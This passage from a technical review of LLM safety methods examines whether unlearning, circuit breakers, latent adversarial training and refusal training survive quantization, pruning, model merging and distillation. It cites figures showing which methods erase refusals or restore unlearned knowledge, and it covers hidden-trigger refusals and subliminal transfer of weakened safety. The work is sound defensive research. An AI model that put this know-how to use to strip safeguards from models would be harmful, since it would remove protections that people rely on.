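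Their method looks for weights where the forget loss is sharply curved compared with the retain loss. During training, it rounds the rows containing those weights, imitating the later quantizer, so the model has to forget despite the rounding. It also updates only the layers that matter most for forgetting. The table compares it with SURE on NEWS at 4 bits, starting from gradient ascent with a retain penalty.

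| Model at 4 bits | Knowledge of the forget set | Knowledge of the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Reference, not trained on the forget set | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| Unlearned, no remedy | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| SURE | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 33.0 | 38.9 |

Both remedies reduce forget-set knowledge to roughly the level of a model never trained on the articles, but they also lower retain-set knowledge by between 8 and 14 points compared with the reference model. When Wang and colleagues replaced the default quantizer, they got forget-set scores of 36.9 with AWQ and 37.9 with GPTQ, so their method doesn't depend on one particular way of rounding.

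Low-rank adapters are a simpler option. Abitante and colleagues froze the original weights, trained adapters at learning rates of at least 10⁻⁴, and merged them into the model before quantizing it. In their best result on BOOKS, knowledge of the novels was zero at both full precision and 4 bits. Retain-set knowledge was 62.2 at full precision and 50.3 at 4 bits, nearly as high as the original model's at each precision. On NEWS, the same method barely unlearned anything, even at full precision.

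This is weaker support for adapters than it seems, because the team's models without adapters didn't recover the novels at 4 bits either, so there was little for adapters to fix. The BOOKS result does show that a 4-bit model can be both strongly unlearned and usable.

Mishra and Mehreen instead added a term to the training objective that pushes the model's output scores on the forget set at least a fixed distance from their original values. They say this preserves forgetting at 4 bits, but their results on NEWS don't support that. At 4 bits, the unlearned model scored 49.5 on forget-set knowledge without the extra term and between 47.4 and 53.1 with it, depending on the settings, compared with 54.4 for the original model. A large change in the output also doesn't guarantee that forgetting survives quantization, since it can come from many tiny weight changes that rounding may remove.

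Developers could also leave the important weights unrounded. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) scores each weight by how strongly it affects safety and fairness losses, minus its effect on general ability. It keeps the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. The method is meant for ordinary safety training, but it would suit RMU well because the developer knows exactly which weights RMU changed. Keeping 7% of a model at 16 bits and the rest at 4 averages about 4.8 bits per weight, which would make the model roughly a fifth larger than a fully 4-bit one. RMU's edit would then not be rounded at all, although rounding in earlier layers would still slightly change the activations that reach it.

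### Refusal at low precision

Refusal differs from unlearning because the model still has the knowledge but has learned not to use it in certain situations. How much refusal survives quantization varies widely between models and tools.

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared quantized versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In seven of the 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, with the largest drop in Llama-3.2-1B with GPTQ, while writing quality stayed level or improved. But in a 4-bit format from GGUF, a family of formats popular for running models on personal computers, the refusal rate changed by at most 2.7 points, according to the study's main grader. The fact that a model is quantized to 4 bits is therefore a poor guide to whether it will still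 refuse harmful requests.

Some of Kadadekar's models lost most of their refusals after quantization. A developer who tested only the capabilities of quantized builds, as the K2-Horizon team did, would have released them.

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found smaller and less consistent effects in Qwen3-4B. The model fulfilled 14.7% of unsafe requests at 16 bits, 13.3% at 8 bits, 19.0% with plain 4-bit rounding and 11.0% with AWQ. With only 300 requests, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Plain 4-bit rounding more clearly raised the share of requests to deceive that the model went along with, from 42.7% to 53.7%.

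The smaller Qwen3-1.7B was graded as fulfilling 77.6% of unsafe requests at 4 bits, up from 56.7% before quantization. The share of its responses that were largely repetition also rose, from 3% to 42%, so the automatic grader may have counted some gibberish as compliance.

Some quantization methods also fine-tune the model, which adds a second risk. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three such methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuning on just ten harmless examples. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.3% to between 17% and 42% at 4 bits. It rose almost as much at 8 bits, to between 15% and 42%, even though the rounding steps are sixteen times finer. Rounding is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, and fine-tuning is more likely. Using one of these methods on a circuit-broken model will probably cause the same problems as any other fine-tuning.

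In the same study, AWQ, which involves no fine-tuning, raised the success rate from 29.8% to 42.4% at 4 bits, under a sampling setting that makes harmful replies more likely. The 8-bit version was again almost as bad, at 39.1%. That 8-bit result is hard to reconcile with the rounding argument and with the good results for unlearning at 8 bits. Chen and colleagues propose restoring refusals after quantization by preference training on the weights that matter most for safety, with the full-precision model as a guide.

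Earlier studies of simple quantization also disagree, according to Al Hakim and colleagues. Some found that moderate quantization made models harder to jailbreak. One found that it protected against attacks developed on other models but made direct attacks easier. In Al Hakim and colleagues' own tests, which included Korean and Arabic, safety got worse overall, and the loss was greater outside English. Testing a quantized model only in English could miss that greater loss.

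### What this suggests for circuit breakers and LAT

None of these refusal studies includes a circuit-broken or LAT-trained model, so any prediction is tentative. Kadadekar found that the direction in activation space associated with refusal had barely changed in the quantized models he examined. Its cosine similarity to the original was above 0.97 in every case, including the models that had stopped refusing. If circuit breakers behave similarly, quantization, like fine-tuning, would probably weaken the rerouting more than the detection of harmful text.

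Circuit breaker training stores its rerouting changes in low-rank adapters. If the developer merges the adapters into the weights and then quantizes, these changes go through the same rounding as an unlearning update. They may survive it better than most, because the rerouting loss rewards a drastic change in activations on every harmful example, which should favour large, coordinated weight changes. The developer can also avoid rounding the adapters by quantizing only the original weights and serving the adapters separately at 16 bits, though this takes some extra computation.

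There is a more direct argument that LAT survives quantization. Rounding the weights disturbs the activations in every layer, and refusals should hold as long as the disturbance stays within the limit ε used in training. LAT trains against the worst disturbances its adversary can find, whereas rounding error isn't chosen to break refusals, so the margin may be comfortable. Adding LAT to RMU gave a modest benefit on BOOKS, which is at least consistent with this.

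A developer could test these predictions with little effort by running Zou and colleagues' comparison of activations and a set of jailbreaks on each quantized build. Kadadekar's results suggest that every build needs its own test, because two 4-bit versions of the same model can behave very differently.

### Pruning

Pruning makes a model smaller by removing weights, usually by setting the least important ones to zero. This erases both a removed weight's original value and the safety method's change to it, but leaves the changes to the remaining weights intact. A model that loses half its weights might therefore keep about half of the individual changes, whereas 4-bit rounding keeps only 2% in the example above. So pruning doesn't tend to return a model to its state before unlearning.

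Pruning can also damage safety by removing weights that a safeguard relies on. Al Hakim and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Hong and colleagues, who found that quantization generally preserved trustworthiness better than pruning. Che and colleagues also pruned their unlearned models, but their figures for the strongest attack on each method don't isolate the effect of pruning.

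## Do they survive model merging?

Averaging a treated model with untreated ones shrinks the weight changes that produce the safeguard, and it is hard to predict how much of the effect will remain. In tests of ordinary safety training, between 0% and 95% of it survived. Nobody seems to have published a test of merging a circuit-broken model with other models. The merging tests of RMU and LAT are only partial, and the rest of the evidence comes from ordinary safety training and from unlearning methods that train on outputs.

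### Merging as arithmetic

Merging is easiest to follow through each model's difference from a shared base, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ_base, which researchers call a task vector. The merged weights are

θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

where the coefficient λᵢ sets how much of model i's difference goes in. If the coefficients sum to one, this is a weighted average of the models.

Suppose a developer applies circuit breakers to one copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tunes a second copy on code and a third on medicine, and averages the three equally. Then

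θ_merged = θ_base + ⅓τ_breaker + ⅓τ_code + ⅓τ_medicine

If circuit breaker training changed a weight by 0.003 and the other two runs didn't change it, averaging the three models equally leaves a change of 0.001. With six equally weighted models, the number of experts in each of Cohere's merges, the change would be 0.0005.

Developers also use "merging" to mean folding an adapter into its own base model, which is a different operation. Zou and colleagues trained their circuit breakers as adapters that add BA to a frozen weight matrix W. For an input x, serving the adapter separately computes Wx + B(Ax), and folding it in computes (W + BA)x. The two are equal except for rounding, so folding leaves the safeguard intact. Adding the same BA to a different fine-tuned model counts as model merging, because fine-tuning may have changed the activations that the adapter learned to reroute.

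Averaging adapters can also shrink the change more than a developer intends. If the developer averages the thin matrices A and B separately, using zeros for the two models that have no adapter, the result is (⅓B)(⅓A), a ninth of the original change.

### Why a third of the change need not give a third of the effect

Suppose, as a simplification, that a circuit-broken model's activations on harmful text move in proportion to the weight change. A third of the change then takes an activation a third of the way from its original value h₀ to its rerouted value h, which gives ⅔h₀ + ⅓h. If h is at a right angle to h₀, the goal of rerouting, and k times as long, the cosine between the merged activation and h₀ is

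2 / √(4 + k²)

When h is as long as h₀, the cosine is 0.89, so the activation turns by 27 degrees. When h is five times as long, the cosine is 0.37 and the activation turns by 68 degrees. Circuit breakers often make activations much longer, so a merge might preserve more of the rerouting than you would expect from the coefficient. But in real networks, activations don't change in proportion to the weights, and it isn't known how far they must turn before the later layers fail to produce harmful text.

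Unlearning seems to have a threshold of this kind. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, merged original models with unlearned versions in varying proportions. Across five unlearning methods, including RMU, they describe a common pattern in which the merged models could behave much like the original over most of the range, and forgot strongly only once enough of the unlearned model was present. Word-for-word recall fell before knowledge did, so a merged model might stop reciting a book but still answer questions about it. *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) found no effective unlearned model between an image classifier's original and fully unlearned weights.

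Merging can largely undo ordinary safety training even when the safety-trained model makes up most of the mixture. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged instruction-tuned models with their pretrained bases using SLERP, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. The table shows scores on ToxiGen, a toxicity benchmark where higher is safer.

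| Share of the instruction-tuned model | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (base) | 43.2 | 60.3 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.5 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| 100% | 86.4 | 82.8 |

Mixing in 10% of the base model left Gemma with 35% of the safety gain and Qwen with none. The long flat stretches in the results suggest that the benchmark has a floor, so some remaining safety may not show up in the scores. A developer could still easily overlook the loss, because at an 80% share Gemma kept 83% of its gain in following instructions but only 34% of its gain on ToxiGen.

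Hu and colleagues argue that a merged model is at least as safe as its base, which is already public. Their figures don't quite support this, since the Qwen mixtures all score slightly below the base on ToxiGen. The argument also fails for an unlearned model whose untreated version was never released. WMDP scores stayed within about four points of the instruction-tuned models' scores, but neither model had gone through unlearning, so merging had no suppressed knowledge to restore.

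### Methods that drop small or conflicting changes

Plain averaging shrinks every change by the same factor, but two popular methods treat changes selectively. One of them, TIES, first keeps only the largest changes from each model. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and averages only those with the same sign as the total.

This could either preserve a small safety update or delete it. Suppose RMU changed a weight by +0.001 and code training changed it by −0.003. The merge keeps the negative sign because that change is larger, and it drops RMU's change. If trimming had removed the code model's change, the merge would have kept RMU's at full size, whereas a plain average would have halved it.

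Trimming alone may do little harm to RMU. RMU changes about 7% of the weights in Zephyr-7B, so a trim that keeps the 20% of the model's weights that changed most would keep all of RMU's changes. This holds only if the developer measures the changes from the model to which RMU was applied. If they also include changes from a long fine-tuning run, some of RMU's may be too small to fall within the top 20%. Circuit breakers are more vulnerable to trimming because an adapter spreads small changes over whole matrices.

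DARE drops a random fraction p of each difference and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the expected total the same. Like rounding, this adds noise. In the earlier example of a neuron with 4,096 inputs whose weight changes all push the same way, dropping 90% of the changes would leave an expected shift of 4.1, with random variation of about 0.19. Many developers combine DARE with TIES as DARE-TIES, which can still remove a safeguard's changes if their sign is opposite to the winning one.

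Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, tested how the size of a safety update affects the outcome of merging. They trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT to refuse jailbreaks and another to grade how harmful medical prompts are, then merged the two with equal weights. They trained the refusal model on either 262,000 examples or 9,000, with 9,000 matching the number used for the grading model. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks refused, with the surviving share in brackets. The original model refused 28.7%.

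| Model | Refusal trained on 262,000 examples | Refusal trained on 9,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal model before merging | 88.0 | 77.0 |
| Plain average | 81.1 (88%) | 58.8 (62%) |
| TIES | 82.2 (90%) | 69.2 (84%) |
| DARE-TIES | 85.3 (95%) | 29.2 (1%) |

With the larger dataset, halving the weight change removed only an eighth of the effect. The refusal updates from that dataset were four to five times as large as the grading updates in each layer, and they dominated every merge. With the smaller dataset, DARE-TIES went from the best method to the worst and removed almost all the added refusals. The model trained on the smaller dataset also refused less before merging, so the size of the update may not be the only cause.

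The grading skill had the smaller weight change in the main experiment, and its accuracy dropped from 77.0% to at most 12.9% after merging. Some of this drop may come from the merged model refusing to give a grade, but safeguards that take little training could be at similar risk. Circuit breakers took 150 training steps, while the larger refusal run could take up to about 49,000 with the same batch size. Circuit breakers may still change the weights a lot, which a developer can check before merging by measuring how much each parent model's weights changed.

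### Unsafe parents, and ways to favour the safe one

Merging with an unsafe parent is a further problem because that parent's difference from the base model may push the merged model directly towards complying with harmful requests. Choudhary and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, which found that one misaligned model can compromise a merge with aligned ones.

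The merging method can counteract this. *LED-Merging* (2025) uses gradients to find the neurons that matter most to each parent and keeps conflicting updates apart. When it merged a safety-tuned Llama-2-13B with several specialists, HarmBench attacks succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 35% when the weight differences were simply added and 28.25% for the safety-tuned model alone. With Llama-3-8B, merging in a code model with a 61.25% attack success rate produced a model with a rate of 14.75%.

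A developer could also give the circuit breaker's difference a coefficient of 1 and the other parents smaller ones, since the formula doesn't require the coefficients to sum to 1. Going above 1 is risky. When Hu and colleagues raised the coefficient on the whole instruction-tuning difference from 1.1 to 2.0, one model's instruction-following score fell from 75.4% to 10.3%.

### Restoring safety by merging

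Merging can also restore safety that fine-tuning has weakened. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) merges the weight changes that make a model an expert in medicine or finance with those that make a general-purpose model from the same base safe. The resulting Llama-3 models were substantially safer, with little or no loss on tests in their field.

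The equivalent for circuit breakers would be to average a fine-tuned model with the circuit-broken version it started from. This halves all the weight changes from fine-tuning, including any that damaged the safeguard and those that taught the new task. If the safeguard has a threshold, the developer would have to find a mixture that is past it and still good at the task.

### Unlearning by merging

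Some methods use merging to do the unlearning. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) merged the adapters from two unlearning runs, one that had forgotten too much and one that had forgotten too little. Their overall scores were 0.481 and 0.504 before merging. TIES merging raised this to 0.806, but linear merging lowered it to 0.244, so merging can go badly even when both models have been unlearned. Despite its high score, the TIES-merged model was seriously damaged. When asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in, it replied with a string of sixes, and it scored 0.35 on 50 common-knowledge questions, compared with 0.88 for the original model.

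*Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) similarly uses TIES to combine image models that have each unlearned a different concept. *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024) describes another approach, in which a developer fine-tunes a model on unwanted material and then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the target model.

Subtraction truly removes unwanted material if it entered the model through merging. In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a separate model on each portion of the data and merged up to 2,500 of them. To delete one portion, they retrained its model in exactly the same way and subtracted the resulting weight changes from the merged model, which left the weights as if that portion had never been included. This method can't remove hazardous biology learned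 in pretraining, because there is no separate set of weight changes to subtract.

### When every parent has the treatment

If all the parent models have the same safeguard, averaging them won't necessarily weaken it. He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) tested a case like this for LAT in *Locket*. They used refusal training with LAT to make adapters that each block one ability, such as mathematics or summarising, and then added several adapters to one frozen model. Simply adding them made the model refuse everything, so they capped the strength of the combined adapter. The model then refused every blocked task in the main tests and stayed within seven points of its original scores on other tasks. But they ran their jailbreak tests only on models with a single adapter, and none of the merges included a fine-tuned model without LAT.

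Averaging treated models may even make unlearning last longer. Cheng and Amiri took two models unlearned with negative preference optimization, found a path of good models between them, and averaged the two with three models from the path. The averaged model resisted relearning from Wikipedia text markedly better than a model unlearned in the usual way. WMDP accuracy also fell from 24.1% to 21.5%, but this means little because guessing scores 25%.

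Parents treated with RMU should all share the same random direction u. Separate runs normally draw different random targets c·u, and two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles. If activations average along with the weights, merging two such parents gives a target only c/√2 long, or 71% of the intended length, and merging three gives 58%. Circuit breakers don't have this problem in this simple model, because the average of several activations at right angles to h₀ is also at a right angle to h₀.

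It takes less work to treat the shared ancestor once, before the parents diverge. The safeguard is then part of θ_base and keeps its full weight in the merge. Each parent's fine-tuning can still erode it, but averaging cancels some of the erosion if the parents drift in unrelated directions. For example, if four parents drift the same distance in unrelated directions, their average drifts half as far. Averaging doesn't reduce the erosion if all the parents damage the safeguard in the same way.

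For a developer who controls the whole pipeline, applying the safeguard to the merged model is simpler than applying it to every parent model. It takes one run, and that merge can't weaken a safeguard added afterward. Developers who release open weights can't do this for merges that other people make.

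## Do they survive distillation into a new model?

Unlearning can survive distillation and even become harder to reverse, but the best evidence comes from students that start with random weights. A production student may instead start from pretrained weights that already contain the unwanted knowledge. There appears to be no published test of distilling a circuit-broken teacher. The nearest test of LAT measured the choices a model makes, so it provides little evidence about resistance to jailbreaks.

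### What reaches the student

A student is trained only on its teacher's outputs for a chosen set of prompts, either as text or as next-token probabilities, which carry more information. It does not receive the teacher's weights or activations. For example, RMU's random target c·u can influence the student only through its effect on the teacher's predictions.

Distillation could be an advantage for unlearning. If RMU leaves hazardous knowledge in the teacher's later layers but stops it from affecting the outputs, a student that starts with random weights can't get that knowledge from the teacher.

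Distillation is more of a problem for circuit breakers. Their retain loss keeps the teacher's outputs on ordinary prompts nearly identical to the untreated model's, so a student that copied those outputs perfectly would nearly be copying the untreated model. The student can learn the safeguard only if some of the prompts trigger it, and even then the teacher may produce meaningless text, which many developers would filter out of the training data.

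LAT has a similar weakness. The adversary perturbs the teacher's activations only while the teacher is being trained, so the student learns from the teacher's unperturbed behavior. It might learn to refuse the same requests but not to keep refusing when its own activations shift. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) gives some reason to worry about this, reporting that in image classifiers a more robust teacher doesn't always produce a more robust student.

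### Copying a model that never had the knowledge

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, started with an ideal case. They trained a reference model with both wanted and unwanted abilities, and an "oracle" with only the wanted ones because its training data left out the rest. In the language experiment, the models had about 100 million parameters. The reference model learned from a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and the oracle from the English alone. In the arithmetic experiment, the models had about 300 million parameters, and multiplication and division were the unwanted abilities.

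The team then trained the reference model to match the oracle's output probabilities on both kinds of material, until almost no difference remained. The reference model had now unlearned perfectly, judging by its outputs. The team also trained a randomly initialized network to match the same oracle.

Finally, they fine-tuned both students and the oracle on the unwanted material for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates and recording the best score at each point. The student that began as the reference model quickly regained the unwanted ability, while the one that began with random weights relearned it at about the same speed as the oracle.

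The two students had the same teacher and ended up with nearly the same outputs, so the difference almost certainly comes from their starting weights. This is unusually clear evidence that a model can behave as if it lacked an ability and still keep most of it in its weights.

### Distilling an unlearned model

A developer who needs unlearning usually won't have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues replaced the oracle with models unlearned by gradient difference, RMU, or maximum entropy (MaxEnt). MaxEnt trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens on the forget set. They distilled each model into a randomly initialized student of the same size, using the pretraining data and as many updates as pretraining took. Every student relearned more slowly than its teacher, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

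The gain was smallest for RMU in arithmetic, where the goal was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The original model scored 87.5% on addition and subtraction and 86.8% on multiplication and division. After unlearning, the MaxEnt teacher scored 80% and 1.3%, while the RMU teacher scored 62% and 6.8%, which is worse on both counts. Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation works less well when the teacher has a poor trade-off between forgetting and retention. *DUET* (2026) supports this. When a teacher badly damaged by gradient ascent was distilled, the student had poor general knowledge and hadn't unlearned effectively either.

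RMU may have been poorly tuned for such small models. The language experiment used the same target norm (6.5) and retain weight (1,200) that Li and colleagues chose for Zephyr-7B, a model about 70 times larger. RMU raised the model's loss on English from 4.94 to at least 5.46 at every learning rate tested, compared with at most 4.99 for MaxEnt. A better-tuned RMU teacher might pass on its unlearning more successfully.

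### Damaging the weights instead of starting again

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. Lee and colleagues' cheaper alternative, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), damages a copy of the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation from the undamaged version. The damaged weights are

θ_perturbed = (1 − α)·θ_suppressed + α·β·N

where θ_suppressed is the unlearned model's weights and N is a set of random weights like those of a new network. The number α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the size of the noise. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = β = 1 the student starts from random weights. Distillation continues until the student regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

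More damage made unlearning harder to reverse but took longer to repair. In the language experiment, an α of 0.2 already slowed relearning noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. The size of the noise mattered much less. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Even 60% of the compute needed to retrain a large model is enormous, but a developer can choose a lower α. At α = 0.6, the repair took about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic.

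The team also tested UNDO on WMDP with the public model Gemma-2-2B, after unlearning with either RMU or MaxEnt. They set α to 0.25 and β to 0, which shrinks every weight by a quarter and adds no noise. Relearning was slower in both biology and cybersecurity, even under the most effective of several fine-tuning attacks. But MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and UNDO balanced resistance and general ability no better than competing methods did.

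Distillation failed to repair stronger damage. MMLU accuracy was 55% in the original model, 49% after UNDO with α = 0.25, 37% with 0.35, and 25% with 0.6, which is chance. Lee and colleagues attribute this to limited compute, since they distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount used to pretrain Gemma. That is plausible, and a company with the full pretraining data could probably repair far more. Still, UNDO has matched data filtering only in models with 100 and 300 million parameters, and only for abilities that are easy to separate, such as Korean and English.

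### Students that start from pretrained weights

Distillation in a production pipeline often looks more like Lee and colleagues' unsuccessful case. In *Motif 3* (2026), the student starts as a general model that has already gone through SFT and then learns from seven specialists. For each token the student writes, it receives a single number, the log-probability the relevant specialist gives that token. If such a student had learned hazardous biology in pretraining, a specialist that had undergone unlearning could teach it to stop showing the knowledge, but the knowledge would probably stay in its weights.

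The same applies to teachers trained specifically for safety. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a second model from Beam's pretrained checkpoint on safety data, then distilling it together with a capability teacher into the final model.

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tested distillation as a way to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a pretrained model. The teacher was a *Deep Ignorance* model trained on filtered data, and the student was Zephyr-7B, which has this knowledge. They distilled on biology text from WMDP and compared the result with RMU. The table gives WMDP biology accuracy before and after fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics, and average accuracy on four general tests before fine-tuning.

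| Model | Biology, before | Biology, after | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered teacher | 24.6% | 25.2% | 42.2% |
| Zephyr-7B distilled from it | 31.3% | 32.0% | 51.4% |
| Zephyr-7B with RMU | 28.1% | 36.3% | 56.9% |

The distilled student's score barely moved, while RMU's rose by eight points, most of it in the first pass through the data. In the oracle experiment, a student with pretrained weights relearned quickly, but Lee and colleagues fine-tuned it on the unwanted material itself. This test used mathematics problems, which contain no biology, so the distilled Zephyr may still have the knowledge in its weights and recover it if trained on relevant text.

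It also solved only 17.9% of the grade-school problems before the mathematics fine-tuning, compared with 32.5% for the RMU version. The result is still promising for developers who mainly worry about benign fine-tuning on unrelated data.

Shang and colleagues studied refusal in their main experiments. They distilled models into SmolLM2-1.7B and then fine-tuned the students on the same mathematics problems. Before this fine-tuning, fewer than 3% of harmful requests succeeded with each student.

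| How the student became safe | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary safety post-training | 14.2% |
| On-policy distillation from a safety-post-trained teacher | 15.8% |
| Distillation on text from a safety-pretrained teacher | 15.5% |
| On-policy distillation from a safety-pretrained teacher | 5.2% |

Refusals lasted only when the teacher had learned safety during pretraining and graded text that the student wrote. On-policy distillation lets the teacher correct the student in situations the student actually gets into. Circuit breakers and LAT are applied after pretraining, so the 15.8% row is the closer comparison, although that teacher had only ordinary safety training. The benefit also disappeared when at least 20% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful.

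### How the knowledge can come back in

Lee and colleagues' distillation data included Korean text, even though the student was not supposed to learn Korean. This did no harm because the student copied the teacher's predictions, and the teacher no longer predicted Korean well. The result would be different if the developer also trained the student to predict the actual text.

Suppose that a share λ of the loss rewards predicting the actual next token and the rest rewards matching the teacher's probabilities. A student that fits this loss perfectly gives each token the probability

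λ·p_text + (1 − λ)·p_teacher

where p_text is how often the token really comes next. Take λ = 0.1, a teacher that spreads its predictions evenly over 100,000 tokens, and a passage in which the next token is certain. The student gives the right token a probability of about 0.1 and every other token 0.000009. It would still pick the right answer almost every time on a multiple-choice test, so even a small amount of ordinary training on hazardous text could defeat the unlearning.

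A student can also learn hazardous knowledge from an untreated teacher, and removing hazardous prompts from the distillation data may not prevent this. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) found that students could learn memorized facts from a teacher's probabilities even when the researchers had held those facts out of the students' training. In *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026), students gained knowledge of subjects missing from the distillation data but tended to lose it when they learned from later teachers.

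In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-1.7B teacher on science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark and had it write sequences of numbers. Training Qwen3-0.6B on those numbers raised its ARC score from 50.0% to 56.3%, whereas numbers from a teacher without the ARC training lowered it to 47.4%. Two students from the Gemma family barely changed, and part of the gain could be skill at answering such questions rather than knowledge of science. This is far from a transfer of detailed laboratory knowledge, but a developer who distils from an untreated teacher should still run WMDP on the student, even if the data contain no biology.

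### Would a circuit breaker reach the student?

Mansurov and colleagues also tested something closer to a circuit breaker, a teacher that refuses any prompt containing a hidden trigger and otherwise behaves normally. Their teachers refused 99% to 100% of prompts with the trigger. Students trained on the teachers' written answers to ordinary prompts refused only 1.1% of prompts with the trigger on average, hardly more than before distillation. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities on ordinary prompts refused 57.5% on average, and one refused 85.5%.

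These results are for the trigger that transferred best. It consisted of common words such as "name" and "many", so the distillation data contained parts of it. Ordinary prompts contain little that resembles a request for a weapon, and circuit breaker training limits changes on ordinary prompts. So a circuit breaker would probably transfer less well than this trigger through probabilities, and hardly at all through ordinary written answers. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) also found that a behaviour tied to a trigger didn't transfer, but its teacher model had learned the behaviour only weakly.

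The closest test of LAT gave a more encouraging result. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used a variant of LAT to make two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people to reach a business goal and one less willing. They then trained smaller models on each version's correct answers to science and reasoning questions unrelated to safety. The table shows how often each model avoided the harmful option in workplace scenarios.

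| Model | Harm-accepting version | Harm-avoiding version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B teachers | 24.9% | 56.3% | 31.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B students | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B students | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 points |

These students showed 75% to 88% of the teachers' gap, although neither shared the teachers' base model. Much of the effect came from the about 2% of answer tokens where the two teachers would have chosen different words. Ignoring those tokens in training cut the gap to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.5 for Granite. The effect was weaker and less consistent with teachers based on a Mistral model.

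This doesn't show that resistance to jailbreaks survives distillation. The students showed no consistent pattern on HarmBench, but neither version of the teacher differed significantly from the original model on that benchmark, so the students had no such difference to learn. Tang and Yen used LAT to change the model's preferences, which can affect word choice almost anywhere, but resistance to perturbed activations may not affect ordinary answers at all.

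### When teacher and student share their starting weights

A teacher's traits can also pass to a student in another way when the two models share starting weights. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al.) found that a student could pick up a preference for owls by training on number sequences written by a teacher with that preference. The effect appeared only when both models came from the same base model.

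A simple approximation shows why shared weights help. Suppose the teacher's treatment changed the shared weights by a small amount Δ. This changes the teacher's outputs on the distillation prompts by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move by a multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and Δ is a multiple of ‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher's treatment whatever the prompts are about. This isn't guaranteed for a student with different weights, because its J is different.

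The same approximation suggests that circuit breakers and RMU survive ordinary distillation poorly. If the retain loss works perfectly, the treatment doesn't change outputs on ordinary prompts, so JΔ is zero and the student doesn't change at all. The better a safeguard preserves ordinary behaviour, the less of it ordinary distillation can pass on.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later repeated the number experiments with small Pythia models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, and found that shared weights help transfer but aren't strictly necessary. Among students that ended up with a stronger preference than any control model, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, 6.0 points when they shared only their initial weights before pretraining, and 0.8 points when both the initial weights and the order of the training data differed.

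A teacher can also pass on the loss of a safeguard this way. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened refusals in two chat models by shifting their activations while they generated text. They then trained fresh copies of the same models on the weakened teachers' answers to at most 1,000 harmless prompts. At the strongest setting, harmful requests succeeded 97% of the time with the Llama-2-7B teacher and 33% with its student, compared with 2% for a student of the normal teacher. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 92%, 60% and 6%. The Llama student took on about 32% of the damage to its teacher's refusals, and the Qwen student about 61%. However, the shift applied to every prompt, so it left traces in the harmless answers. A circuit breaker's retain loss would suppress such traces.

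Applying these defenses to the student before distillation doesn't avoid the problem, because distillation then acts as further fine-tuning. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distilling on harmless tasks made already safe students from several model families more likely to comply with harmful requests.

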